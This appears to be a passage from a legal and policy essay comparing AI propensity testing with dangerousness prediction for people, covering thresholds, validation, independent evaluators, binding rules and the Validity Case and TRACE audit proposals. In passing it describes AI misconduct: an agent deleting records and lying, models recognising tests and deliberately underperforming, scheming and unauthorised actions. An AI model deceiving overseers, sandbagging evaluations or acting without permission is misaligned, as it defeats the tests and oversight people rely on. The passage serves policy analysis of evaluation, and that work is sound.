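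Mukundan and colleagues, writing about AI judgments of people, suggest a better approach to such cases. The decision-maker should ask whether the proposed action is justified at every value the evidence supports. Suppose any probability from 2% to 25% is credible and the threshold for a ban is 10%. Neither a ban nor unrestricted release is justified across that range, but requiring human approval is, because its threshold is about 1%.

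### Alarming results and reassuring ones

If an evaluator reports that an AI agent deleted a customer's records and lied about it, other people can read the transcript, rerun the task and judge whether the scenario pushed the model into it. These checks are necessary because reviewers in the UK sabotage study rejected every flagged run they checked. But if reviewers confirm the misconduct, it shows that the model is capable of it, even if the test conditions differed from real ones.

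Reviewers can't check a clean result as thoroughly as a finding of misbehaviour. They can confirm that the model behaved well in every transcript, but not that it would have done so if it hadn't recognised the test.

Risk scores were better grounds for releasing people than for confining them. But a new AI model has no record of conduct outside its tests, and it will act far more often than a released prisoner. A law that allowed earlier release for low-scoring models, copying the best use of risk scores for people, would therefore rely on AI assessments where they are weakest.

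Acting on alarming results also has a drawback, because a developer that can't launch a model whenever it finds misconduct has a reason to look less hard. The law would therefore have to require the tests and let outsiders run some of them.

### Four uses in law

The safest use of a propensity assessment is to prompt further inquiry. Even weak predictions about people carried some information, and a false alarm that leads to a month of extra testing does little damage. *Ewert* supports this use because the Canadian prison service had to investigate its tools once it knew of a concern, even though no one had yet proved them wrong. In Ernest Smith's case, prosecutors used an examination of his fitness for trial as evidence for a death sentence, so a law that lets a regulator order tests should specify what else the regulator may do with the results.

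A regulator could also treat the assessment as one factor in a structured judgment, alongside the model's capabilities, safeguards and intended use. Clinicians who rated a fixed list of factors before reaching a judgment predicted violence about as well as formulas did, which supports this approach. The EU Code takes roughly the same approach. In the text Zacherl reproduces, companies must define levels of risk by a model's capabilities and "may additionally" use its propensities.

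*Loomis* shows the weakness of this approach, because nobody can easily check how much weight a judge gave the score. An AI regulator could reduce the problem by recording a provisional decision before seeing the propensity results and a final decision after. A reviewer could then see what difference the results made.

A binding threshold would keep a model off the market unless its misconduct rate was below a fixed figure. Slobogin makes the best argument for such binding rules. He thinks the public won't accept large cuts in imprisonment without some assurance that most of the people released won't commit serious crimes. He argues that risk tools can provide that assurance while limiting the discretion of judges and parole boards. A fixed limit could similarly restrain a developer under commercial pressure.

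England's IPP sentence, which left prisoners to show that they were safe, is the main warning against making developers prove that their models are safe. A developer that had to prove the absence of a rare harm would need about 28 million clean runs, while a limit it could meet with 3,000 runs would establish little. Developers might also train their models to pass whatever test the law specified.

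In a lawsuit after a model has done harm, the court has to decide what happened and whether the developer took reasonable care, not predict what the model will do. If the developer knew that the model had failed a test and released it anyway, the result is good evidence of carelessness. It is weaker evidence of what happened, for the same reason that American courts restrict character evidence about people. A general tendency to deceive doesn't prove that the model deceived this plaintiff, and a log of the conversation would usually be better evidence. Where *Daubert* applies, the other side could also ask how often the test is wrong.

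Kaminski points out that lawsuits compensate victims and let experience of actual harm correct the rules, while AI risk regulation usually does neither. But a developer may test less if it fears that its results will help a plaintiff.

### What to require before relying on a result

The failures of dangerousness prediction suggest seven conditions that an AI propensity assessment should meet before it is used for anything beyond prompting further inquiry. The table's judgments of cost and feasibility are rough.

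| Condition | Cost | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| A defined harm and period | Very low | Yes for specific acts; hardly for "power-seeking" |
| Published error rates | Moderate | For common misconduct, not for rare disasters |
| Validation in the setting of use | High, and it recurs for each kind of use | For large users with good records |
| Independent assessors | Moderate | Partly, because few people are qualified |
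| Disclosure of unfavourable validation studies | Very low | Yes |
| Expiry after model changes | Moderate to high | For major changes, not for every small edit |
| Corroboration by observed conduct | Moderate | Only once somebody is using the model |

The definition should name acts instead of traits. Graders can look for "sends data outside the company without permission" more consistently than for "untrustworthy". Caban found a similar difference when he and three AI models separately classified 55 research papers. Their agreement on which statistic a paper reported was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.54 on whether the paper had used a suitable statistic correctly, which takes more judgment.

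Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 for any scoring that decides whether a system goes into use. Automated graders may fall short of that. In one study he cites, two people agreed at 0.84, but the best automated grader reached only 0.57 and a panel of three AI models 0.43. Paying people to label a few hundred transcripts would cost little compared with training a model, but it would show only whether the grader was reliable. Measuring how well a test predicts conduct requires comparing forecasts with behaviour after release, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT conversations. Companies that follow the EU Code must already build in a safety margin that reflects factors such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is difficult unless developers publish that history.

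Mukundan and colleagues would split validation between the company that supplies an AI system, which would provide evidence of the system's abilities and limitations, and the organisation using it, which would have to show that this evidence applies locally. A large bank could do this by running a new model on a month of its own past cases. A small clinic probably couldn't, so a regulator might have to accept one study for many similar clinics.

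Under the Code, an independent evaluator must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and should usually have at least 20 business days for testing. But the developer still appoints the evaluator, who may therefore favour the developer, as forensic experts favoured the side that hired them. A regulator could instead charge the developer a fee and assign an evaluator at random, if there were enough qualified people.

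Disclosure takes almost no resources, but a legal duty may not be enough to secure it, as the handling of the VERA-2R study in Australia showed. A public register could list every validation study when it is commissioned, before anyone knows the result, so that a missing report would be obvious.

An assessment should expire when the model changes enough to undermine it. Under the Code, if a company deliberately changes a model and the change undermines the earlier safety case, the company must complete a new assessment before offering the changed version. Companies also normally report on their most capable models at least every six months. Developers adjust models too often to repeat every test each time, so a law might require full retesting after new training or access to new tools, and a short check after smaller edits.

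Requiring observed misconduct would resemble the overt-act rules in civil commitment. A developer can gather this evidence by first releasing a model to a small group of vetted users. Waiting for an act that causes catastrophic harm would be reckless, so regulators would have to rely on lesser acts, such as an agent's attempt to use a tool without permission.

### Should binding rules cover propensities at all?

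A good argument for leaving propensities out is that capability tests are easier to trust. When a model carries out a working cyberattack in a test, evaluators know that it can. A model without that ability can't do the same harm, whatever its tendencies, and limiting access to a capable model also guards against people who would misuse it. A measured tendency may change with the wording of a prompt, with further training, or when the model recognises that it is being tested. An official certificate of good behaviour might also make users less careful, much as a psychiatrist's opinion made Texas jurors more comfortable with their verdicts. Few current propensity tests would meet all seven conditions.

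The opposing argument is that a rule based only on capabilities can't distinguish a well-behaved model from a dangerous one. As models improve, more of them will cross any fixed capability limit, and the rule will have to restrict them all. OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra were deceptive behaviour and unauthorised actions, not excessive ability. Capability tests are also accurate only if the model is trying. A model may recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform, which the Code counts as deception, so an evaluator who ignores propensities can't fully trust a low capability score.

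The second argument is stronger, but it doesn't make good propensity scores trustworthy. A rule that works in only one direction would take both arguments into account. If people confirmed that a model had committed an act on a specified list, its developer would have to restrict it until retesting showed the problem was fixed. A clean score alone would never lift a restriction that the regulator had imposed because of the model's capabilities. But until the first incident, the rule wouldn't catch a model that misbehaves only outside tests.

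### Limiting claims to their evidence

Two recent proposals would require institutions and developers to state exactly what their evidence supports. The first, the Validity Case, was designed by Mukundan and colleagues for AI judgments about people. An institution lists each claim a decision depends on and explains what its measurements mean, what could undermine the inference and why the evidence applies to these people in this setting. It also states what use the evidence justifies, who will answer challenges and which changes would require a new assessment. An assessor then reaches one of four findings.

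| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on the claim |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Stop relying on the claim, and reconsider past decisions |

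Their main example is an employer that wants to reject job applicants automatically, using a model that predicts who will stay for a year. Its managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is making a forecast, judging applicants' character and claiming that automatic rejection improves hiring. Accurate predictions about past employees support only the forecast, and only for applicants who resemble those employees.

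An AI developer could make the same mistake by saying that a model is honest and ready to manage customers' accounts because a grader labelled few of its test responses deceptive. The test supports the claim that few responses were labelled deceptive, but the model's honesty and its readiness for the job are two separate claims that the test doesn't support.

One part of the Validity Case doesn't transfer well to AI models. Mukundan and colleagues insist that uncertainty must never count as proof that a person has a bad quality, a principle that protects human dignity. Uncertainty doesn't prove that a model has a bad tendency either, but a regulator can reasonably withhold permission until the developer provides better evidence. Mukundan and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether the procedure improves decisions, and that completing the form proves nothing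 by itself.

The second proposal, by Vishwarupe and colleagues, is the Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation (TRACE). It addresses whether a result from a test also holds in real use. The auditor quotes the developer's claim and restates it in measurable terms, fixing any limit on the misconduct rate in advance. The auditor then repeats the test in conditions that resemble real use, and removes possible clues one at a time, such as wording typical of a benchmark, to find out which ones affect the model's behaviour. The result determines what the developer may still claim:

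- A stable claim, such as "the model can deceive users", survives for the conditions in which the auditor observed it.
- A degraded claim, such as "the model deceives users in 5% of cases", becomes a looser statement about the likely rate.
- An inverted claim, such as "the rate will stay below 10%" when the evidence points to a higher one, no longer applies to real use.
- An undetermined claim counts as weakened until someone gathers the missing evidence.

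The auditor's report prints the original claim beside the restricted one. It also gives the model version, the cases the auditor excluded and the share of the original test that the auditor repeated. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied TRACE to the training that OpenAI and Apollo Research used against scheming. They found that the evidence supported the claim that covert behaviour fell in the reported tests, but didn't establish that it would stay low in real use.

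Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied TRACE only to published accounts of past incidents. They expect that developers might train models to behave well in the auditor's version of real use, or keep rewording a claim until it passes the audit. They think the main question is who decides what real use looks like. If the developer alone decides, it keeps the advantage over regulators that the audit is meant to reduce, much as Australia's Department of Home Affairs kept its advantage over defendants with the VERA-2R. They therefore want independent auditors or the organisations that use the model to take part in the decision, and outsiders to be able to challenge the chosen conditions.
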